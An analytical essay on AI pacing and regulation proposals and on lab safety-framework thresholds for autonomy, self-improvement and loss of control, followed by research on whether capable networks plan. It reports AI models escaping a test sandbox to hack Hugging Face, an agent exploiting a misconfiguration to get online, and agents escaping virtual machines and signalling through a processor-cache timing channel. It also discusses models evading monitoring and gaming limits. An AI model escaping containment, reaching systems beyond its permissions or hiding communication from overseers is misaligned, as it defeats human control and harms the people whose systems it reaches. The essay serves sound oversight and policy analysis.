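A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their capability scores were 130, 133 and 140. These figures weaken the claim that pretraining determines what a model can do. Pachocki could answer that later training only draws out existing abilities, but a legal limit would still have to be based on the abilities a model shows.

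Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach an agent to chase its score or pursue the wrong goals. Cohen worries about reinforcement learning because it could turn an imitator of human text into a planner. So if planning is the main danger, a perplexity limit on its own might increase it.

Kaplan's evidence on this point is suggestive at best. In Anthropic's automated tests, misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained models got larger, from a score of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He adds that the models' growing awareness of being tested complicates this result. A larger model that recognizes a test might behave better during it.

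Larsen, Lifland and Westover, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, support the idea but describe further problems in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A developer could cheat by building a capable model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite and it would never reach the limit. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. For example, a change in how the developer divides text into tokens might be cheating or ordinary research.

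They also worry about an *overhang*. If developers keep discovering better training methods that the limit stops them from using, those methods accumulate. A company that broke the agreement, or a rival that stole the methods, could advance very quickly. MIRI's treaty restricts research partly for this reason, and Larsen and colleagues would also like to limit progress in pretraining methods.

They still favour the limit overall. An overhang does more harm than good only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained, and developers might lift the limit gradually or never. A reasonable third party could make a shared dataset for comparing companies' models. They treat the gap around reinforcement learning as a reason to add other limits, and think a first agreement would make those easier to add.

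Kaplan would combine several measures instead of relying on loss. He suggests benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors who work inside the company. The monitoring tests would be especially useful to someone who cares about planning, because a system would need to evade monitoring to escape control.

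### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Amodei published his own proposals on the same day as Altman and Brockman. In September he had argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He now asked the US Congress to write parts of this into law. He still considers a halt or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, its benefits are large, and he thinks safe development is possible.

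Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the five principles in detail:

1. Developers would assess risks when they begin to train a new frontier model and when they begin to use it internally, as well as when they release it.
2. Government agencies or authorized third parties would test and audit models. Authorities could block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses unacceptable risks.
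3. Independent evaluators would have access similar to that of employees.
4. Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the authorities could extend this period.
5. Authorities could block training or deployment when a model reaches a certain capability but its safety and security don't meet the standard for that level.

The fifth principle is the clearest example of a capability rule. Like OpenAI's proposal, it lets capability rise if safeguards rise with it, but Amodei would give the final decision to a public authority. The waiting period instead restricts one *use* of a capable model. It is meant to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement.

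The length of the wait greatly affects how much a model can help develop its successors. If a company finishes a much better model every 120 days, a 90-day wait would leave each model only 30 days to help before a newer one arrived. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying out on its own, would leave 106 days. During the wait, Anthropic would still use the new model for safety and security research if it had found the model safe to use internally.

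According to The Decoder, Anthropic had already proposed a framework in June 2026 that would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The first two are mainly capabilities that people could misuse, and the other two concern what a system might do with little supervision. Like California's legislators, Anthropic would choose which companies to regulate by their size and then consider both kinds of danger.

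The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that it would be strong enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says he doesn't know how to specify a risk report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy of its own. He has a similar worry about mandatory tests, since the leading companies already test their models and requiring them to do so changes little unless a bad result has consequences.

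Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Under such a ban, no one would have to decide which safeguards are good enough, but someone would have to decide which systems are too powerful, preferably before a company builds one. That decision would depend heavily on the measure used. A ban based on pretraining loss could have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while one based on benchmark scores could have stopped its o3.

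## How AI developers' safety frameworks treat autonomy and capability

Legislators have not yet agreed on what to measure, so the most detailed thresholds now in use are in developers' own safety frameworks, the published policies that tie safeguards to thresholds. The EU and California require the largest developers to have such a framework but let them set most of the thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic both began by testing for autonomy directly, but later shifted their attention to what a model can do in particular fields, especially AI research.

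### OpenAI's 2023 scale for autonomy

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a beta published in December 2023, had four tracked categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and *model autonomy* (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI gave two reasons for including autonomy. The first was that autonomy enables large-scale misuse, because the operation can adapt and resist attempts to shut it down. The second was that a model needs autonomy to copy itself out of the company's computers, improve itself or acquire resources.

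| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when someone explicitly tells it to |
| Medium | Complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, such as renting a cloud server or finishing a freelance job; or do well-specified coding tasks on a small body of code |
| High | Carry out new, open-ended machine learning work in a company's real code that is a significant step toward self-improvement |
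| Critical | Survive and copy itself in the outside world at a profit with minimal instruction; or get its own weights past current security; or do AI research with no human help |

OpenAI scored each model before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that score was high or lower. OpenAI therefore could not release a model with high autonomy unless safeguards lowered its score to medium or below, even if the model had no capability in weapons or hacking.

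The levels describe how well a model could work alone, not how much freedom it is given, so this was really a capability threshold. The scale also switches halfway up from measuring chains of actions to measuring AI research, so a model that could run an online shop for months but was very poor at machine learning would probably have stayed at medium.

### The 2025 split

In April 2025, OpenAI split its autonomy category into three parts in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company fully tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that self-improvement met all five criteria and that it did not yet understand the other two parts well enough to fully track them.

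| Part of the old category | New status | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| AI self-improvement | Tracked Category | Security controls at High; a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Long-range Autonomy: carrying out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Research Category | A report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is also High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
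| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation: surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources | Research Category | OpenAI would turn it into a Tracked Category |

After this change, long-range autonomy could stop a release only in combination with a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company has mature evaluations for its Tracked Categories and is still developing them for its Research Categories.

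The self-improvement thresholds measure how useful a model is to researchers. A model reaches High if its effect, compared with 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it speeds up progress fivefold for several months, so that an advance like the one from o1 to o3 takes about four weeks. Neither the High threshold nor the fivefold speed-up strictly requires autonomy, because an assistant can be extremely useful while a person checks everything it does.

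Autonomy is also part of some of OpenAI's other thresholds. A model reaches High in biology if it can help a novice create a known threat, which it could do just by answering questions. It reaches Critical if it can either help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or, once someone connects it to laboratory equipment, complete the whole process of making a biological threat "without human intervention". OpenAI thus treats very good advice and autonomous execution as equally serious, which suits both people who worry about misuse and people who worry about loss of control.

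Protection against a misaligned model has more gaps. Only the cybersecurity category triggers it, as the review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out. A model that reaches High in self-improvement triggers only security controls, mostly against theft. The reviewer still preferred the new version to the old one because it covers misalignment risk when OpenAI uses a model internally.

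### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the company's first model to reach the High threshold in cybersecurity. Critics including the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said OpenAI had skipped safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them for this model. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) covers the dispute and its revival in July.

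In the risks column of one table, OpenAI's 2025 framework warns that a model able to get around monitoring or sandboxes (isolated environments for running untrusted software) could undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". In the neighbouring safeguards column, the framework calls for protection against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale, but it includes no condition about autonomy.

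OpenAI read the first column as limiting the second. On that reading, a model without long-range autonomy doesn't pose the risk and so doesn't need the safeguard, and the company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. The critics read the second column literally, so a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to require the safeguard.

Another part of the framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. The entry for Long-range Autonomy calls for a misalignment report when an autonomous model also reaches High in any Tracked Category. For cybersecurity, that entry would be largely redundant if a High rating already triggered the same kind of protection. But it would still matter for biology and self-improvement, where a High rating alone triggers no such protection. OpenAI could also easily have written the condition into the safeguards column if it had wanted one there.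 The critics' reading seems slightly more natural, though the wording is unclear enough that neither side was unreasonable.

The two readings differ mostly in who has to prove what. An appendix to the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI may use to show that a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm. So even if the critics were right, OpenAI might have met the requirement by testing the model's autonomy and documenting that the model failed the tests. On OpenAI's reading, it didn't have to make that case unless the model showed long-range autonomy. Poor evidence about autonomy therefore counts against release on the critics' reading but in favour of it on OpenAI's. The evidence was likely to be poor because OpenAI was still developing its evaluations for long-range autonomy.

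When a threshold requires two properties, an error in either test can let a dangerous model through. For example, a cyber test might detect 90% of the models that exceed its threshold, and a less mature autonomy test might detect 60%. If their errors are independent, a rule that requires both results detects only 54% of the models that have both properties. The combined rule also produces fewer false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, the combined rule flags 1%. Fewer false alarms may justify the extra misses when the safeguard is expensive and the harm is moderate, but not when a single miss could be catastrophic.

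The dispute resumed in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The models reportedly worked on their own for days. The founder of the Midas Project argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI could no longer use its earlier defence for these models.

The incident doesn't show whether OpenAI was right about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was a different, older model. Following the critics' reading might not have prevented the attack either, because the safeguard applies to large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could argue that an isolated test is not deployment. A rule about access might have been more useful, because the models caused the damage by reaching systems they were never supposed to reach.

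Some experts made the more serious charge that the models had passed the *Critical* threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

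Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the internal model looked very much like a Critical one. The founder of the Midas Project agreed, based on a plain reading of the threshold, but noticed a loophole because the flaws exploited in the Hugging Face attack may not have covered every level of severity. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold but promised a technical report.

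In September, OpenAI applied the Critical label to a separate model, Astra. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework's 2023 beta had set the threshold at exploits across *all* software projects, so under that wording OpenAI could have argued that Astra did not qualify.

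### Autonomy combined with deception

OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to explain how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The new framework sets a much lower bar for severe harm, counting a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

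Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it has a category for loss of control. OpenAI says the tiers reflect a model's autonomy, its ability to deceive and its potential for unsanctioned action.

| Tier | Ability to do the work | Ability to deceive or escape oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable on complex tasks with many steps, but below human experts | Has basic awareness of its situation; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
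| 2 | Broadly equal to an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Can reliably evade detection in many kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Better than the best experts on most complex projects, and able to work alone for long periods | So stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out escape from human control |

The tiers' mix of capability, planning and awareness is fairly close to Carlsmith's account of the danger, but it leaves out motive. The tiers describe only what a model could do, so a model can reach tier 3 without any motive to escape. They also leave out permissions, so giving a tier 2 model a company's passwords wouldn't move it to tier 3.

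As with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model might have only one of the two properties. For example, it could surpass every human expert while its written reasoning remained honest and easy to monitor. Such a model would meet half the description of tier 3 and perhaps none of the second half of tier 2, and OpenAI gives no rule for placing it. The company calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. The tiers may become easier to apply if the two properties tend to rise together, and InfoCom reports that OpenAI has found its models harder to monitor as they become more capable.

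OpenAI uses the tiers to judge the risk that remains after safeguards, and doesn't deploy a model if that risk exceeds an acceptable level. Because no tier carries a fixed penalty, the company has more room to consider access and permissions, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether OpenAI has broken its own rule.

### Anthropic's shift from task length to research

Anthropic first measured autonomy by the length of the tasks a model could do. In the version history of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which dates from September 2023, Anthropic (2026) describes an early benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The company replaced the policy's placeholder tasks with ones it thought better, and later admitted that the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment before such a change.

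By March 2025 Anthropic had moved its focus to AI research and set two thresholds. A model crossed the lower one, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capability. At the lower threshold, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had dealt with them.

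Anthropic therefore avoided the problem that OpenAI ran into with GPT-5.3-Codex. Replacing a junior researcher takes both technical skill and the ability to work alone, so one threshold covered both, and Anthropic could apply the safeguard without a separate finding about autonomy. But it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed that threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but conceded that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like.

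Anthropic had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than the earlier Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is a reasonable response to an unreliable test, because writing an unnecessary report is less of a burden than a delay.

### Version 3 and its new thresholds

Later that month Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3 relies on regular Risk Reports covering all its deployed models and on a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals. It also has a category for high-stakes sabotage, which depends on a model's access as well as its capability. A model that only translates documents has little opportunity for sabotage, but the same model might have a great deal if Anthropic let it edit the code used to train later models. This threshold comes closer than any other in these frameworks to the limits on permissions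 that Osogami and Mitchell recommend.

The new research threshold moved in the opposite direction, away from individual models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise expect in two. For the second, Anthropic must also find it plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

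In April Anthropic clarified that its threshold refers to progress in AI capability, not researchers' productivity. If researchers write code twice as fast but still wait just as long for computers to run their experiments, the pace of progress may hardly change. A company could double its pace of progress by buying far more chips, but that wouldn't meet the threshold unless AI also contributed substantially.

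Meeting this threshold doesn't require much autonomy. In November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic based on internal data and interviews with staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, added that METR didn't think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Supervised systems may therefore be enough to speed up AI development in a way that a test of autonomy would miss.

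### A threshold that no model had crossed

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated one day earlier, and Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner notes that both can be true because the policy lets the company act on an acceleration it expects but has not yet observed.

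This makes sense because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only in hindsight. But outsiders can't check a forecast as easily as a test result. METR said it couldn't describe forecasts for future models because of Anthropic's redactions, and Anthropic said it had redacted information that could help other developers speed up.

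Even the data on past progress were hard to interpret. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below the threshold of a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version and thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. If normal progress were 10 points a year on some index, no measure of AI progress would be precise enough to distinguish the calculated 19.7 points from the 20 needed to reach the threshold.

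Crossing the threshold has modest consequences. Anthropic plans to record all critical development activity and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans security research and systematic assessments of alignment. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone.

Anthropic has already completed a related goal, which was for its own search for ways around its safeguards to outperform all the participants in its public bug bounties. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says an automated system achieved this in October for the filters against biological weapons, almost three months ahead of schedule.

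Critics object that version 3 sets no clear point at which Anthropic would stop development. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays Calvin's complaint that the policy abandons Anthropic's earlier commitment to slow down or stop if it can't show that the risks are under control, even if other companies continue. Calvin also complains that the company's separate framework for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal use, which is where AI speeds up AI research. In its April revision, Anthropic states that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, but it could do so without a policy, so the clarification gives outsiders little more to rely on.

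### Google DeepMind and the main thresholds compared

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets *critical capability levels*, and its 2025 versions include levels for instrumental reasoning. These concern whether a model understands its own situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. They resemble the second column of OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers and relate more closely to planning than most thresholds do. When a model reaches one of the company's alert thresholds, internal bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan, according to the framework text quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison.

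| Threshold | What it measures | Role of autonomy | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology | Help for novices with known threats | None | Safeguards against misuse before release; security controls |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | Automating or scaling attacks | Disputed condition for one safeguard | The same, plus protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use |
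| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Exploiting many hardened systems, or new attacks from a general goal | Part of the definition | A halt to development until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, loss of control (2026) | Skill at long tasks, and evading oversight | Part of the definition | A judgment about remaining risk |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (2025) | Automating entry-level AI research | Implied by the job | An analysis of misalignment risks and how the company has reduced them |
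| Anthropic, automated R&D (2026) | Replacing all researchers, or doubling the pace of progress | Needed only for the first | Monitoring, security and alignment plans |
| Google DeepMind, instrumental reasoning (2025) | Awareness and stealth sufficient to undermine control | Implied | A response plan that internal bodies approve |

No threshold in the table measures only how long or how freely a system acts. Autonomy appears only as something that makes another capability more dangerous. The thresholds also don't depend on how a model reaches its decisions, so a system that meets Cohen's definition of a long-term planner could cross all of them or none.

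### OpenAI's pauses and restrictions in 2026

Developers have relied on access limits much more in practice than in their frameworks. On 18 August OpenAI announced changes to its safety practices after finding that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. Many projects involving Astra or cyber research also remained paused until they could meet a tougher security standard.

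OpenAI paused frontier training again in late September. According to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*, an agent in training had used a misconfiguration to get online and reached an outside chatbot. The company restarted training on 1 October without a live internet connection. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the replacement as an "offline world" of stored web pages, where agents can practise browsing without accessing real sites. Agents can communicate only with other authorized agents.

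OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal use and public release), with a safety review before a model moves to the next. By November the company had also introduced *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, and it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its standards.

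"Access" can mean what a model is able to reach or who is able to reach the model, and OpenAI restricted both.

| Measure | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Pauses in training (August and September) | Capability, for a short time |
| Largest reinforcement learning run on hold | Capability, for as long as the hold lasts |
| Astra and cyber research paused until security improves | Capability and use of the model, until the work meets the standard |
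| No live internet during frontier training | What the model can reach |
| Communication only between authorized agents | What the model can reach |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | Who can use the model |
| Safety cases and stage reviews | Neither directly; they are conditions for further training or wider access |

The known limits on capability were brief. The September pause lasted less than two weeks, while the ban on live internet access was still in place in mid-November. The difference makes commercial sense, since a pause stops the company's main work and a sandbox lets it continue. The sandbox may be the better measure against escape during training, but it does almost nothing to prevent misuse, because a model that learned hacking offline can give a criminal the same advice after release.

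A sandbox's security also depends on the capability of the model inside it. OpenAI had kept a few network connections open for services such as logging and authentication. When it had its own agents attack the system, they found flaws in almost all of these services that gave them some internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Engadget adds that agents escaped from the virtual machines meant to isolate them. They also found a way to signal to one another by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI says it has patched these flaws. A stronger model may find others, so access limits probably need retesting each time capability rises.

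Anthropic has used a similar mix. It has begun to restrict internet access for its newest models, and it postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. Amodei said no safety or security incident prompted the decision. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes new computing clusters with very restricted access, which should make it harder for hackers to steal models. The company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and fixed over 18,000 security flaws.

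### Policies behind practice

Much of this is not yet in the frameworks. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. It does not appear to have published the new version by early December, even though it wrote in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI designated Astra under the old version.

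Anthropic's policy seems equally unsettled. Version 3.3, from May 2026, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and was still the latest version at the start of July. In mid-November, Zinner found nothing newer on the policy page than the August risk report. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering an update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. The company doesn't currently expect that it could safely let Claude design its successors without meaningful human oversight.

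OpenAI's blog posts are the basis for its ban on live internet access during training. The company says it will lift the ban when better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't said what those safeguards would have to achieve.

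## Can an AI system be highly capable without planning?

None of the main thresholds in developers' safety frameworks depends on whether a model plans. This hardly matters if every highly capable system plans, because a rule against highly capable planners would cover the same systems as a rule against all highly capable systems. But if some highly capable systems don't plan, regulators could restrict planners and still allow systems like Scientist AI.

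### What each answer predicts

An AI system can plan in several places. A separate program can run the search, using a neural network along the way, as in most chess engines. The network itself can search within the single calculation that turns an input into an output. A language model can also search in the text it writes before it answers.

If capability and planning are separable, some network should do very well at a hard task without planning in any of these places. Otherwise, removing the search program should either make the system much less capable or leave a network that has learned to search internally. Good results alone can't show which is true, because the network may be searching internally, so researchers also have to look inside it.

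### Chess without a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to replace a chess engine's search with the predictions of a trained neural network. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, an engine that does search, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. Stockfish produced 15.3 billion estimates at 50 milliseconds each, or about 24 years of continuous computation.

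They then trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to predict Stockfish's estimates. The network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. No search program works through the opponent's possible replies.

The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, a grandmaster-level rating. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so memorization can't explain the result.

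Search still helps a lot. These are the ratings from a tournament between programs, which are not comparable with the rating against people:

| Network | Rating without a search program | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (move-choosing network) | 1777 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (move-choosing network) | 2292 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2299 | 2711 (Stockfish, its teacher) |

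Under the standard rating formula, a player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)) per game. Leela without search would score about 4% against Leela with search, and the new network about 9% against its teacher.

Even this network searches one move deep, in the sense that it lists the legal moves, predicts how good each one is and picks the best. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to name the best move directly. These solved 65.7% of a smaller set of puzzles, while networks of the same size that evaluated each legal move solved 83.3%. Most of the difference probably comes from the amount of training data, since each position provides one example of a best move but about 30 examples of legal moves to evaluate.

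The network also needed some help from a planner, the chess engine Stockfish. Because the network has no memory of its previous moves, it could alternate between two winning strategies in an easily won position without finishing either. When its five best moves all had estimated win probabilities above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the researchers used Stockfish to choose among them.

The more important qualification is that the training data came from search, so Ruoss and colleagues moved most of the search from playing to training. They say their method needs a strong teacher and is unlikely to do much better than it. Their result suggests that a system can skip much of the search at run time if another system has already done it.

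### Look-ahead inside a chess network

The network might also have learned to look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated this in a similar network, the part of Leela that chooses moves, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. This network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal numbers, called *activations*, for each of the 64 squares.

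The researchers selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

Researchers can check this by *probing*, which means training a small second model to read information from a network's activations. The probe predicted where the player's second move would land with 92% accuracy. On a copy of the network with random settings, its accuracy was only 15%, so the probe wasn't computing the answer itself.

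A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so researchers also intervene. In *activation patching*, they run the network on a slightly altered board, copy the activations for one square into a run on the original board, and see whether the chosen move changes. Patching the square of the player's second move reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's own square and the one the researchers had altered, patching the most sensitive other square would lower it only to about 37%.

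Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the second move's square back to the first move's. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, was enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than 10% of puzzles.

This is good evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often led the network to choose the other, as would be expected if it considers both. Cruz also found information about moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, although the signal was weak by then and varied greatly with the type of position.

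Leela's strength therefore doesn't show that a system can play chess well without planning. Jenner and colleagues suggest that Ruoss's network may look ahead too, since the two networks are similar in design and strength. But Leela was trained on moves that a search program had favoured, so it might have learned to look ahead by imitating a planner.

Internal look-ahead also doesn't fully determine how Leela plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer selected the correct move but the final layer replaced it with a wrong one, sometimes missing an immediate checkmate.

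Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but its later layers favoured safer moves. When they adjusted the activations to weaken that preference, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. Leela seems to combine planning with learned habits, so it may be more useful to ask how much of its play depends on planning than whether it is a planner.

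### Planning without a planner to imitate

Sokoban is a better test of whether networks learn to plan without a planner to imitate. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one bad push can make a level impossible. Researchers trained networks on it with *model-free* reinforcement learning, which rewards success but doesn't give them a search program or a model of what each move will do.

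*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) reports that the network had an internal plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. The plan influenced what the network did, and it became longer and better over the first few steps. The network also walked in circles at the start of some levels, which gave it more computing time before committing to a push. Training encouraged this behaviour, though nobody had programmed it.

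Extra computing time does help. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later study of the same type of network, cites earlier work in which showing the network the opening position ten times before its first move raised its solve rate by 4.7%. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues used probes to find the network's plan, and suggested that the network searches from both ends of the problem at once.

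The Sokoban results are probably the strongest experimental evidence that capability and planning are inseparable, because rewarding a network for solving puzzles was enough to produce a planner. A law that applies only to systems designed to plan might not cover this network, since its developers designed it to solve puzzles.

However, Sokoban is unusually favourable to planning because its mistakes are often irreversible. The network is also recurrent, meaning it reuses its earlier activations and can improve a plan over several steps. Its plans concern only the current level, so they aren't evidence of the lasting goals in Cohen's argument.

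### Rhymes chosen in advance

Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of its language models plans rhymes by choosing the rhyme words in advance, even though language models write one token at a time and are first trained to predict the next one. Studies from 2026 suggest that some models do this earlier than others.

In couplet experiments, a model receives a first line, perhaps ending in "fright", and writes a second line that rhymes with it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) sets a fairly strict standard for saying that the model planned the rhyme. A probe must detect the coming rhyme at some earlier point, and replacing the activations at that point with those from a couplet with a different rhyme must change the ending.

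Two models of similar size can differ in whether they plan ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that changing activations at the line break before the second line of a rhyming couplet could switch the rhyme in Google's Gemma2 9B but not in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma has an internal feature that is active on words rhyming with "night" and also at the break after the first line, but not after the second, when no rhyme is due. Llama has a similar feature for the words, but it isn't active at the break after the first line.

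*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that a third model, Qwen-3 14B, starts the second line of a rhyme with little planning. The model retrieves the sound it has to match from the end of the first line only as the second line nears its end. This mechanism appears in the larger models in the study, which suggests that at least some of the mechanisms involved develop as models grow.

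A model can therefore write a rhyming couplet without choosing the rhyme before it starts the line. A model that does choose early may do so without searching, since it can keep a target sound available without comparing several possible endings. The planning covers only a few words, and these open models are small compared with leading commercial ones. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a leading model plans when it designs an experiment or writes a large program.

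### Reasoning models

A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can work through before producing an output. This may be one reason Leela's look-ahead is weak by the seventh move. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can propose an approach, work out where it leads, abandon it and try another.

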